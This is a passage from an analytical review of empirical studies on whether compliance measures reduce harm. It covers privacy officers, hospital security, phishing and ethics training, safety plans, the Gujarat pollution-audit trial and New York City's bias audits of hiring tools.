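Waldman also points to products that seem to have been designed with little thought for privacy. Snapchat told users that their pictures would disappear, but recipients could save them in several ways. The first version of the game Pokémon Go got full access to the Google accounts of players who signed in through Google. Because these examples are all failures, we can't use them to estimate how many similar mistakes privacy officers prevented elsewhere.

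For a later article, *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman interviewed privacy professionals, engineers, and executives at companies that sell privacy products. He applies Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance to privacy and argues that documents such as policies and completed assessments increasingly replace actual protection.

### Whether the samples explain the disagreement

Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading officers, who probably worked at companies that took privacy more seriously than most. The officers were also describing their own achievements. Their accounts are good evidence of what a strong officer tries to do and what is possible at a willing company, but not of what the typical officer achieves.

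Waldman's sample has different problems. He found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees, who tend to know people like themselves, and many of the rest at technology conferences. He doesn't claim they represent the industry. Some worked at start-ups, which may have had no privacy officer. Engineers may also not notice an officer's influence. If the officer persuades a vice president to drop a feature that would track users' location, the engineers may never hear of it and would truthfully tell an interviewer that privacy staff played no part in their work.

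The two sides' findings probably differ partly because officers give a rosy account and engineers a realistic one. But Bamberger and Mulligan told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed engineers and others at the same firms, so the choice of companies may matter as much as the choice of employees. A study that picked companies at random, interviewed officers and engineers at each one, and then tested what data their products collected could settle much of the disagreement. Neither side did this or measured whether having an officer reduced violations.

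The two accounts agree more than the dispute suggests. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong action from a regulator were better at building privacy into their products. Both accounts also imply that a senior officer needs people in the business units to carry out the policy. An officer who can speak to the board but never meets the engineers can easily end up with good policies but products that protect privacy poorly.

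### Security and breaches in US hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to study outcomes because their data breaches often become public and there are detailed records of their security tools. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 to learn whether tools such as encryption and intrusion detection prevented breaches, and whether this depended on how seriously a hospital adopted its technology.

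They distinguished "substantive" adoption, in which a hospital builds a practice into its daily work, from "symbolic" adoption, in which it mainly wants to look responsible. Nobody can observe the difference directly from a list of tools, so the researchers used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over the nine years. They checked whether the groups differed in the ways their theory predicted.

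The results mostly matched the researchers' expectations. Hospitals in the symbolic group were more likely to be small, old, for-profit or religious, to belong to smaller hospital systems and to adopt new technology slowly. The researchers also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but these hospitals turned out to be the opposite.

Hospitals with more security tools didn't have fewer breaches in either group. In the symbolic group, the risk of a breach rose over time for hospitals with more tools. In the substantive group, the risk rose from 2005 to 2006 and then stayed roughly flat. By 2013, a hospital with an average number of tools was about 38 percentage points more likely in the model to have a breach if it was in the symbolic group than if it was in the substantive group.

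This evidence against cosmetic compliance is partly circular. Angst and colleagues used a model to form groups from the hospitals' breach histories, then called the group whose risk rose "symbolic", so it is unsurprising that this group had more breaches. The evidence that these hospitals adopted tools for show is that they had the predicted characteristics, but hospitals with those characteristics may have more breaches for other reasons. For example, a small, old hospital may have less money to fix problems.

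The symbolic group must also be small. Only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the 38-point gap is roughly right, the group includes at most about one hospital in 18. The study is therefore not evidence that most hospitals' security is merely symbolic.

The breach data are another weakness. If a hospital system suffered a breach, the researchers counted every hospital in it as breached, reasoning that most systems share patient records. Their total of 938 breaches therefore counts many events more than once. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, probably because a few large systems were breached.

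Better detection could also explain why having more tools was associated with more breaches, since a hospital without intrusion detection may never learn of a break-in. The researchers suggest instead that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers. They also checked whether the association arose because hospitals bought tools in response to breaches, and changing the timing in the model made little difference to the results.

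Kwon and Johnson's *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018) comes closer to testing a review duty. They studied a federal program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. To get the money, a hospital had to attest that it met standards that included analyzing its security risks and correcting weaknesses. They matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't, and used difference-in-differences to compare changes in their breaches.

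The results depended on the kind of breach. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but didn't improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. The study found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by insiders, which fits the idea that reviews are better at catching mistakes than at stopping people who break the rules on purpose.

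This is some of the better evidence that a review can reduce harm. But hospitals chose whether and when to attest, and matching can correct only for differences the researchers could measure. The program also changed more than security, and staff learning a new records system may have made more mistakes at first and fewer later. That would produce the same pattern in accidental breaches even if the risk analysis had no effect.

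Two other studies by the same pair give less support to compulsion. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), which covers 243 hospitals, Kwon and Johnson found that compliance had no effect on security at hospitals with well-developed security operations. Those hospitals may already have been doing what the rules required. The other study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years. Johnson explains in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that hospitals that invested in security before a breach did better afterward than those that invested in response to one, but the benefit was smaller when they invested early under outside pressure. Hospitals that invested voluntarily may have been more careful to begin with, or they may have chosen tools that suited them better than the ones a regulator had in mind.

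### Why the officer's own effect is unknown

None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring a privacy officer. The hospital studies test security tools and attestation, and HIPAA required every hospital in them to have a privacy official throughout the study period. Most of the companies in the interviews chose to appoint an officer, and the European surveys measure the officer's position rather than how organizations treat personal data.

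The GDPR doesn't provide an easy test either. A researcher could compare countries that first required officers in 2018 with Germany, where most companies of any size already had to have one, much as the Dodd-Frank study compared banks that had to change with banks that didn't. But the GDPR also brought much larger fines and a general duty to report breaches, so an improvement could have come from the fines. Few organizations had to report breaches before 2018, so there is also no good baseline.

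A change in German law offers a more promising comparison. In addition to the GDPR's three criteria, Germany requires an officer at companies where a minimum number of people regularly process personal data by computer, and in November 2019 it raised that minimum from 10 to 20. Many companies with 10 to 19 such people could then drop their officer, while slightly larger ones couldn't. Comparing the two groups before and after the change would come much closer to isolating the effect of the requirement. However, the pandemic a few months later may have affected the groups differently, and some of the newly exempt companies would have kept their officer anyway.

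The test would need random inspections on both sides of the threshold rather than counts of reported breaches, because the officer is often the person who reports breaches.

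## Required staff training

US health privacy rules require hospitals to train their staff as well as name a privacy official. Like most large employers, hospitals also usually require a yearly computer security course. Much of it covers phishing, which is the use of emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The effect of phishing training is unusually easy to study, because an employer can send fake phishing emails and count who clicks, without relying on anyone to report mistakes.

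### Annual security training at UC San Diego Health

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed ten fake phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large California medical center, sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee received one email a month for eight months.

Every employee had to take the annual security course, so the researchers had no untrained group for comparison. They compared employees by how long ago each had last taken it. The medical center assigns the course when someone joins and again a year after they complete it. Because people joined at different times, in any given month some had just finished the course and others had finished it almost a year before. In earlier studies, people's scores on security quizzes improved after training but fell back within one to five months. If the annual course worked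 the same way, recently trained employees should have clicked less often.

Employees who had taken the course recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it longer ago. For each additional 30 days since the course, the estimated odds of clicking fell by 0.2%, with a plausible range from a 0.4% fall to no change. Over a year, that range is a fall of zero to about 5%, which almost rules out a benefit that fades over the year. Employees who were overdue for the course, about 16% of staff in an average month, clicked roughly as often as those who had taken it within the past month.

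The test would miss a lasting benefit from the first course, though. If people learned everything useful then and never forgot it, the time since their latest course wouldn't matter. That would justify training new staff but not repeating the course every year. The test could also miss a small benefit because the recently trained employees probably included more new hires, who may be easier to fool, and the researchers didn't adjust for length of service.

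### Training after a mistake

The medical center also tested training that appears immediately after someone clicks on a fake phishing email. It randomly assigned employees to five groups, this time including a control group. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page, which was either static text or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email. In the control group, they saw only an error message.

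On average, employees in the training groups clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The difference is statistically significant but small. If 1,000 people each received one phishing email, the training would prevent about 17 clicks, though an attacker may need only one click to succeed. The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about a change in vacation policy.

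The average is low partly because few people received any training. Only about 10% of employees clicked in the first month, so the other 90% of the training groups had received no training before the second email. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, so many who avoided the early emails still needed training.

Most training sessions went unfinished. People completed only 24% of them and closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the format. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to click a phishing link later than those who received one but didn't finish it. People who finish training are probably more careful anyway, but completing a static page was not associated with better results. Ho and colleagues take this difference as some evidence that the interactive exercise itself helped.

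A newer study reports success with making people finish their training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company for a year. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The share of fake emails that fooled employees halved within six months.

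The study had no untrained group, and the emails changed from month to month. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, so a run of less convincing emails could produce the same fall. The company's compulsory summer vacation also began about six months after the first emails, and the researchers warn that responses may be lower then. The San Diego paper cites a 2024 study by Daniele Lain and others in which compulsory training worked no better than voluntary training. In that study, training also worked no better than an email warning that future mistakes would have consequences.

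Training after a mistake may even make some people more likely to repeat it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 campaigns that a large research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing a training page still seems to have raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

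The researchers suggest that clicking without bad consequences may embolden people. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. It therefore doesn't contradict the San Diego trial, which compared people who saw training with people who saw an error message. The page's design also seems to matter, since pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the effect.

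### The ethics exam for investment advisers

The evidence from investment advisers' licensing exams is much more favorable. Many US financial representatives who want to give investment advice take the Series 66 exam, on average after about five years in the industry. Through 2009, 80% of its questions covered rules and ethics, such as how advisers may charge clients and their duty to put clients' interests first. A natural experiment began in January 2010, when that share fell to 50% because people had called for more technical material on subjects such as financial markets.

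In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used data on nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers from 2007 to 2017. They found that advisers who had passed the older exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. The absolute difference is small because only about 8% of people in these jobs had any misconduct on record. Those who passed the newer exam had also studied some ethics, so the study measures the effect of a moderate change in emphasis rather than the effect of ethics training as a whole.

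The researchers had to deal with several other explanations:

- **The employer.** They compared advisers who worked for the same firm in the same place and year. This also makes better detection an unlikely explanation, because both groups worked under much the same supervision.
- **Experience.** People who took the older exam had generally qualified earlier, so the researchers adjusted for experience.
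- **Who chose to qualify.** A different exam might attract different people, but the researchers concluded that this couldn't fully account for the result.
- **Knowledge of obscure rules.** Advisers who studied more rules might simply break fewer by accident. But the difference also appeared for fraud and theft, which everyone knows are wrong.

These checks can't remove every difference between people who qualified before 2010 and those who qualified later. An adviser who started out during the financial crisis might be more cautious for reasons unrelated to the exam.

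The result for fraud is surprising, since training shouldn't do much to stop people who knowingly break rules. One of the researchers suggests in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) that the exam has a "priming" effect, in which early exposure to ethics prepares people to behave well later. The least experienced advisers responded most. The exam had little or no effect on people who already had misconduct on their record. It also often had no effect on those at firms where misconduct was common, according to Walsh's MIT Sloan article, also titled *Can ethics be taught?*. So the exam may stop some people from starting to cheat, but it doesn't seem to reform those who already do.

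Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave Wells Fargo after the public learned in 2016 that the bank had opened millions of fake accounts. Such departures are good for the next employer but may leave a troubled firm with fewer people willing to object.

### Harassment training for managers and for all staff

Sexual harassment is harder to measure than clicks on an email, because many victims never complain and training can increase complaints by teaching people to recognize harassment. Surveys of US federal workers avoid some of this difficulty by asking about specific behavior, and they showed no decline as training spread. In 1980, when training was almost unknown, 42% of women said they had experienced harassment in the previous two years. In 1987, after three quarters of federal workers had completed training, the figure was again 42%.

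In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) used the number of women in management as an indirect measure of harassment, because women often leave their jobs after being harassed. They studied 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002, using the same kind of data and before-and-after comparison as in their work on diversity programs.

Managers and ordinary employees usually got different harassment courses. Managers learned how to spot harassment, step in and handle complaints, which treated them as people who could help victims. Employees mostly learned what the law forbids and how the employer would punish violations, which treated them as possible offenders.

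After employers introduced training for managers, the shares of white, Black and Asian American women in management rose. After employers introduced training for all employees, the share of white women in management fell and the shares of the other groups did not change significantly.

The effects also depended on how many managers were already women. In workplaces where women held less than 6.7% of management jobs, manager training raised white women's share by an estimated 16%, or at most about one percentage point. The shares held by Black, Hispanic and Asian American women rose 14% to 16%, but only where women held more than 37.5% of these jobs. The fall in white women's share after employee training also occurred where women held the most management jobs.

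Dobbin and Kalev argue that women managers are more likely to take complaints seriously, but that when white women, the largest group of women managers, become numerous, men feel threatened and resist. This might be right, but a theory that predicts opposite patterns for different groups is easy to fit to the data. The analysis also splits three programs by four groups of women and four kinds of workplace, which gives 48 estimates, and two or three of them would probably look significant by chance. The overall difference between manager and employee training is more reliable.

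This still doesn't prove that manager training reduced harassment. Employers that trained their managers may also have become more eager to promote women. To check this, the researchers looked at diversity training for managers, which should reflect similar priorities, and found no comparable benefit. Other research supports the distinction between the two courses. In laboratory studies, men whose attitudes suggested they were likely to harass often scored worse after lessons on forbidden behavior. Army trainees who took a course on intervening as bystanders were more likely to say, four months later, that they had stepped in to stop an assault or stalking, though people may exaggerate how often they intervene.

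### What may explain the different results

These studies cover different jobs and different kinds of harm, so comparing them can only suggest why some training works. Timing may be one reason. Advisers took the exam before they began giving advice, and the least experienced responded most. The annual security course mostly reaches people who formed their email habits years ago. But the San Diego course also reaches people in their first weeks, and nobody has tested separately whether it helps them.

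The consequences of not learning the material differ too. An adviser who fails the exam can't qualify through it, so candidates have a good reason to study. The San Diego course also has quizzes, which suggests that questions alone aren't enough. Someone can answer a quiz correctly right after watching a video and forget the answer by the next month.

A third difference is what people can do with what they learn. A manager who notices harassment can confront the harasser or start an investigation, while a junior employee may have to complain to the harasser's friend. Advisers also control much of their conduct with clients. Office workers can decide not to click, but they open emails quickly while doing something else, and attackers keep changing their messages. Most workers already know that phishing exists, so explaining it again doesn't address the main problem. Ho and colleagues think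 employers may get more protection from technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

### Why completion rates mislead

At UC San Diego Health, an average of 83.7% of employees were up to date with their annual training, but overdue employees were no more likely to fall for a phishing email than those who were up to date. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research in the field, also notes that completion measures compliance with a training policy rather than awareness. It finds moderate support for short-term benefits from interactive exercises but only limited evidence that training works in the long term.

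Completion rates can also favor the wrong course. In the San Diego trial, people completed 33% of the general static pages but only 16% of the general interactive exercises, because finishing an exercise required answering every question. A manager who wanted a high completion rate would choose the static pages, even though only completing the interactive exercises was associated with fewer clicks later.

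Compulsory training can raise the completion rate to nearly 100% without improving anyone's behavior, since people can let a video play while they answer their email. Attendance records, which Germany's regulator recommends for AI literacy training, don't show who paid attention. An employer can test whether training changed behavior by sending the same fake phishing emails to trained and untrained people and comparing their responses.

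Comparing trained and untrained staff is difficult when everyone has to take the course. UC San Diego Health could have tested its annual training much better by letting a randomly chosen group skip it for a year, but its own policy didn't allow that. A regulator that requires training could permit such exemptions for employers willing to publish the results.

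## Mandatory safety plans and pollution audits

Some laws require an organization to write a full plan for preventing harm, and staff training is only one part of it. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how the US chemical industry's trade association requires plant managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and tell the surrounding community about the risks. Governments have imposed similar duties. Many of the organizations covered have to record injuries or measure pollution, so researchers can study outcomes as well as paperwork.

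### Pollution prevention plans in US states

Around 1990, several US states began to require factories that use toxic chemicals to write pollution prevention plans. In Massachusetts, a plant has to work out where it uses each chemical, look for ways to use less, and update the plan every two years. A state-certified planner must approve the plan, but the plant doesn't have to carry out any of its ideas. Legislators hoped that managers would discover how much money they were wasting on lost chemicals and act without being forced.

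*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws. Plants that had to plan cut their reported toxic releases by more than the others. Since the states didn't require any particular cut, this is encouraging evidence that compulsory planning can change what a factory does.

But states didn't adopt these laws at random. A state that cares enough about pollution to require plans may also inspect more often or offer more help. In Massachusetts, the law that required plans also charged companies fees for using toxic chemicals and gave them free technical advice. The comparison can't separate the effect of required planning from the effects of other measures that began alongside it.

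Changes in reporting are another problem. Data on toxic releases come from estimates that plants send to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. For most chemicals, a plant that makes or processes 25,000 pounds or less in a year doesn't have to report. Suppose a plant cuts the amount of a chemical it processes each year from 26,000 pounds to 24,000, and its releases fall in proportion, from 2,600 pounds to 2,400. Actual releases have fallen by 8%, but the plant no longer has to report the chemical, so recorded releases may fall to zero.

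Planning could also raise reported releases, because a plant that looks closely at its chemicals may find leaks it had never counted. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Independent measurements would show whether actual pollution had changed, but no one takes them at thousands of plants every year.

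Even a real improvement might not last. The first plan should find the cheapest savings, which leaves less for each update to find.

### Written and practiced safety programs in California

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to have an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The program must be in writing and say who is responsible for it. The employer must also have procedures for finding and correcting hazards, investigate injuries, and train workers. The rule combines an oversight officer, training and regular review.

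*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was the first to evaluate the rule's effect on injuries. Its first comparison, of deaths at work, showed no improvement in California relative to other states after the rule took effect. After 1992 the state's rate of fatal injuries fell less than the rate in the rest of the country. This comparison is a crude test of the rule, since many other things affect a state's accident rate. The state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, also inspected only 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year, so most employers had little reason to fear being caught without a program.

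The researchers therefore turned to workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected. An inspector can cite an employer for breaking the general duty to have a program, which in practice usually meant that the employer had nothing in writing. An inspector can also cite a failure to carry out a specific duty, such as training workers or investigating accidents. Mendeloff and colleagues compared injuries before and after each kind of citation, relative to other inspected workplaces:

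| What the inspector cited | Safety record before the inspection | Change in injury rate afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general duty to have a written program | Better than at employers with no program violation | No detectable effect |
| One or more specific duties | Worse | −22% |
| Failure to train | Worse | −44% |

The 22% figure is for inspections that didn't follow an accident. The final version of the study appeared in 2012, and Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers* reports that the study found a fall of at least 20% in the two years after an inspection.

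Perhaps the most surprising result, in the middle column, is that employers without a written program had been safer, on average, than employers who had one and broke none of its rules. Some of them may have trained their workers and fixed hazards without writing any of it down. An employer cited for a missing document can also comply just by writing one, perhaps by copying one of the state's model programs, and that alone probably would not prevent many injuries.

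The drops in injury rates after citations for specific duties are better evidence, though they have weaknesses. These employers had worse records to begin with, so some of the drop may be a return to normal after a bad year. This is more likely for inspections that follow an accident, but injuries also fell after other inspections. The injury rates came from employers' own records, and an employer that has just been cited may be less willing to record injuries.

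The thoroughness of the inspection may matter too. An inspector who asks workers whether they received training will probably notice more hazards than one who asks for a document and leaves. If so, some of the benefit came from the thorough inspection rather than from a better safety program.

A second set of data, from workers' compensation reports, showed no effect from any kind of citation. Those data had large gaps because the state didn't penalize employers for failing to report, so they don't refute the first set's result. But the first set, which did show an effect, mostly covered workplaces with at least 40 employees, while the employers cited only for lacking a written program were mostly small. The first set is therefore a poor guide to what a written program does for a small firm.

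Even if the effect is real, it reached few workers, because inspectors cited the specific duties in only about 5% of inspections. Mendeloff and colleagues estimate that when such a citation makes an employer carry out these duties, it prevents about one injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees and one every three or four years at a workplace with 30. Mendeloff called the effects "real, but not very large" in ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012).

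### Why paper was often enough

Cal/OSHA's *Enforcement of 8 CCR Section 3203* (1992), part of the agency's inspection manual, tells inspectors to interview a sample of employees when they evaluate a safety program. But the agency's leaders told the RAND researchers that inspectors often asked only whether the employer had a written document. By that account, inspectors did not always follow their manual, much as employers did not always follow their safety programs.

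The penalties were also tiny, averaging about $125 for a violation of the program rule, according to ISHN. About one workplace in 80 was inspected each year, so an average employer that ignored the rule could expect to pay less than $2 a year. Unsurprisingly, inspectors on first visits found a missing program about as often after 20 years as they had in the rule's early years. Employers cited once were much less likely to be cited for it again, so an inspection did make them comply, at least with the part inspectors checked.

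Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that an inspector who finds a hazard, such as an unguarded machine, should ask managers why their safety program didn't correct it. British inspectors do something similar with the risk assessments that employers there must write. These inspections would take longer, so Cal/OSHA could do fewer of them, and nobody knows whether the benefit would make up for that. But if managers expected this question instead of only a request for the document, they would have a reason to use the program rather than just keep it on file.

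### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomized trial of periodic pollution audits with the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them.

The audits began in 1996, when the High Court of Gujarat decided that government inspections weren't controlling industrial pollution. It ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in its wastewater and chimneys, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits and employers do for New York City's bias audits.

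The court saw the danger and added safeguards. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification. These rules are sensible, and many audit markets have similar ones.

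The audits didn't work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while the sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost.

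### How the trial worked

The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system of audits in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the usual one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
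- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

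Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked readings at a sample of plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reported reading with one someone else took at the same chimney or drain shortly afterward. Few studies of compliance measure the honesty of reviews so directly.

### What honest auditors reported

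Under the usual system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the readings they reported were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the rechecks, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

Plants that clean up just enough to comply can also produce a cluster of readings just below the limit, but the rechecks would then have clustered there too. They didn't, so auditors had apparently made up figures that looked safe but not too good. They even made some very clean plants look dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring and documenting a very low one.

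The new system changed this. The table uses the researchers' estimates to show what share of readings for all pollutants, in air and water, were within the legal limit:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but didn't disappear. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

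Fifteen audit firms worked under both the usual system and the new one in the second year, and nine had done so in the first. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. Because the same firm told the truth more often when a plant couldn't reward it for lying, the improvement is hard to explain by the new system attracting more honest auditors. It is also hard to blame the usual system's failure on a few bad auditors, which suggests that stricter qualifications wouldn't have fixed it.

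### What happened to emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants that had been under the new system. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, that is about 43 milligrams per liter. Plants that released their wastewater without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per liter, and the legal limit was 30, so a cut of that size would still leave a typical one of these plants far above the limit.

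The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest fifth of plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no detectable change.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. An honest report therefore carried little risk for a plant slightly over the limit, but could lead to a much dirtier plant losing its electricity. The threat was credible because the regulator had disconnected about one in ten of the plants that filed audits in the year before the trial.

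The emissions result is less certain than the honesty result because it depends partly on very high readings at a few comparison plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in emissions shrank by almost half and was only just statistically significant. They argue that the high readings were genuine, since the same plants had also done badly on other tests. Even so, this is a rare case in which researchers could trace how changing a review affected the harm it was meant to prevent.

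The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 more per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. A longer trial might have found smaller effects, for example if plants had learned to bribe the people doing the rechecks.

### Why the parts can't be separated

Each plant in the trial got either the whole package or none of it, so the trial measured only the package's combined effect. Testing each part separately would have meant dividing the 473 plants into many more groups, each too small to give a clear answer.

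The parts also seem to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor might accept rechecks and still file lenient reports, because leniency attracts clients. Random assignment without a fair fee would leave auditors too poorly paid to take samples. A higher fee without rechecks would give an auditor more money for the same invented figures. A part that does nothing alone could still be essential to the package, so even a much larger trial might not show what share of the benefit came from each part.

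Duflo and colleagues have some evidence on the accuracy bonus because it began only in the second year. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest. But auditors also received new plant assignments that year, and they had just learned how the researchers scored their accuracy, which might have made them more careful even without the money.

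Rechecks may also work by themselves. After the colleges rechecked one of an auditor's clients under the usual system, that auditor's reports on other such plants became more accurate, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

A government that copies only one part of the package can't count on the same results. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) created a national system of environmental auditors in its Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors to projects. The rules leave the size of the audit fee and the method of payment to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules on authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

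### More inspections

A regulator that distrusts auditors could instead send out more of its own inspectors. The same researchers tested this in a second trial, run alongside the first and reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and had the extra inspections assigned at random, so the regulator couldn't choose where to send them. Compliance rose only slightly.

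The likely reason is that the extra inspections mostly went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses, it concentrates on the plants it expects to be dirtiest. These may get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants get fewer than one. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators, which are the plants most likely to face a serious penalty. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. This estimate comes from simulations with a model of the regulator's behavior, so it is less certain than the trial's main result.

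The two trials' findings on random selection are compatible. Assigning auditors at random stops a plant from picking a friendly one, but inspecting plants chosen at random ignores what the regulator knows about which ones are dirty. That knowledge was still poor, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits are one way to improve monitoring, because the regulator can use them to decide which plants to inspect next.

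## New York City's annual bias audits of hiring tools

In New York City, an organization whose software for screening job applicants is audited finds and pays the auditor itself, much as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The duty falls on the employer that uses the tool, not the vendor that built it.

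### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies filling jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. They may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire, promote or screen people unless:

- an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year;
- the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website;
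- the employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what qualities the tool assesses.

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. An applicant who distrusts the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The text doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the cost of breaking the law is unclear. At one violation a day, the maximum is $547,500 a year.

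Many hiring tools fall outside the law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring résumés. One interviews the twenty applicants with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other gives equal weight to the score, a recruiter's opinion and a writing test, so it doesn't need one, even if the program gives women lower scores at both employers. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score.

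In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) found that vendors used public comments on the draft rules to press for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted the city to drop the test of how much a tool assists a decision, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept it.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.*

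If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6. The auditor has to calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

US regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. A ratio of 0.6 would attract attention, though it wouldn't prove discrimination, since more of the men might have been qualified. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. The law lets an employer whose tool gets 0.6 publish that number and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

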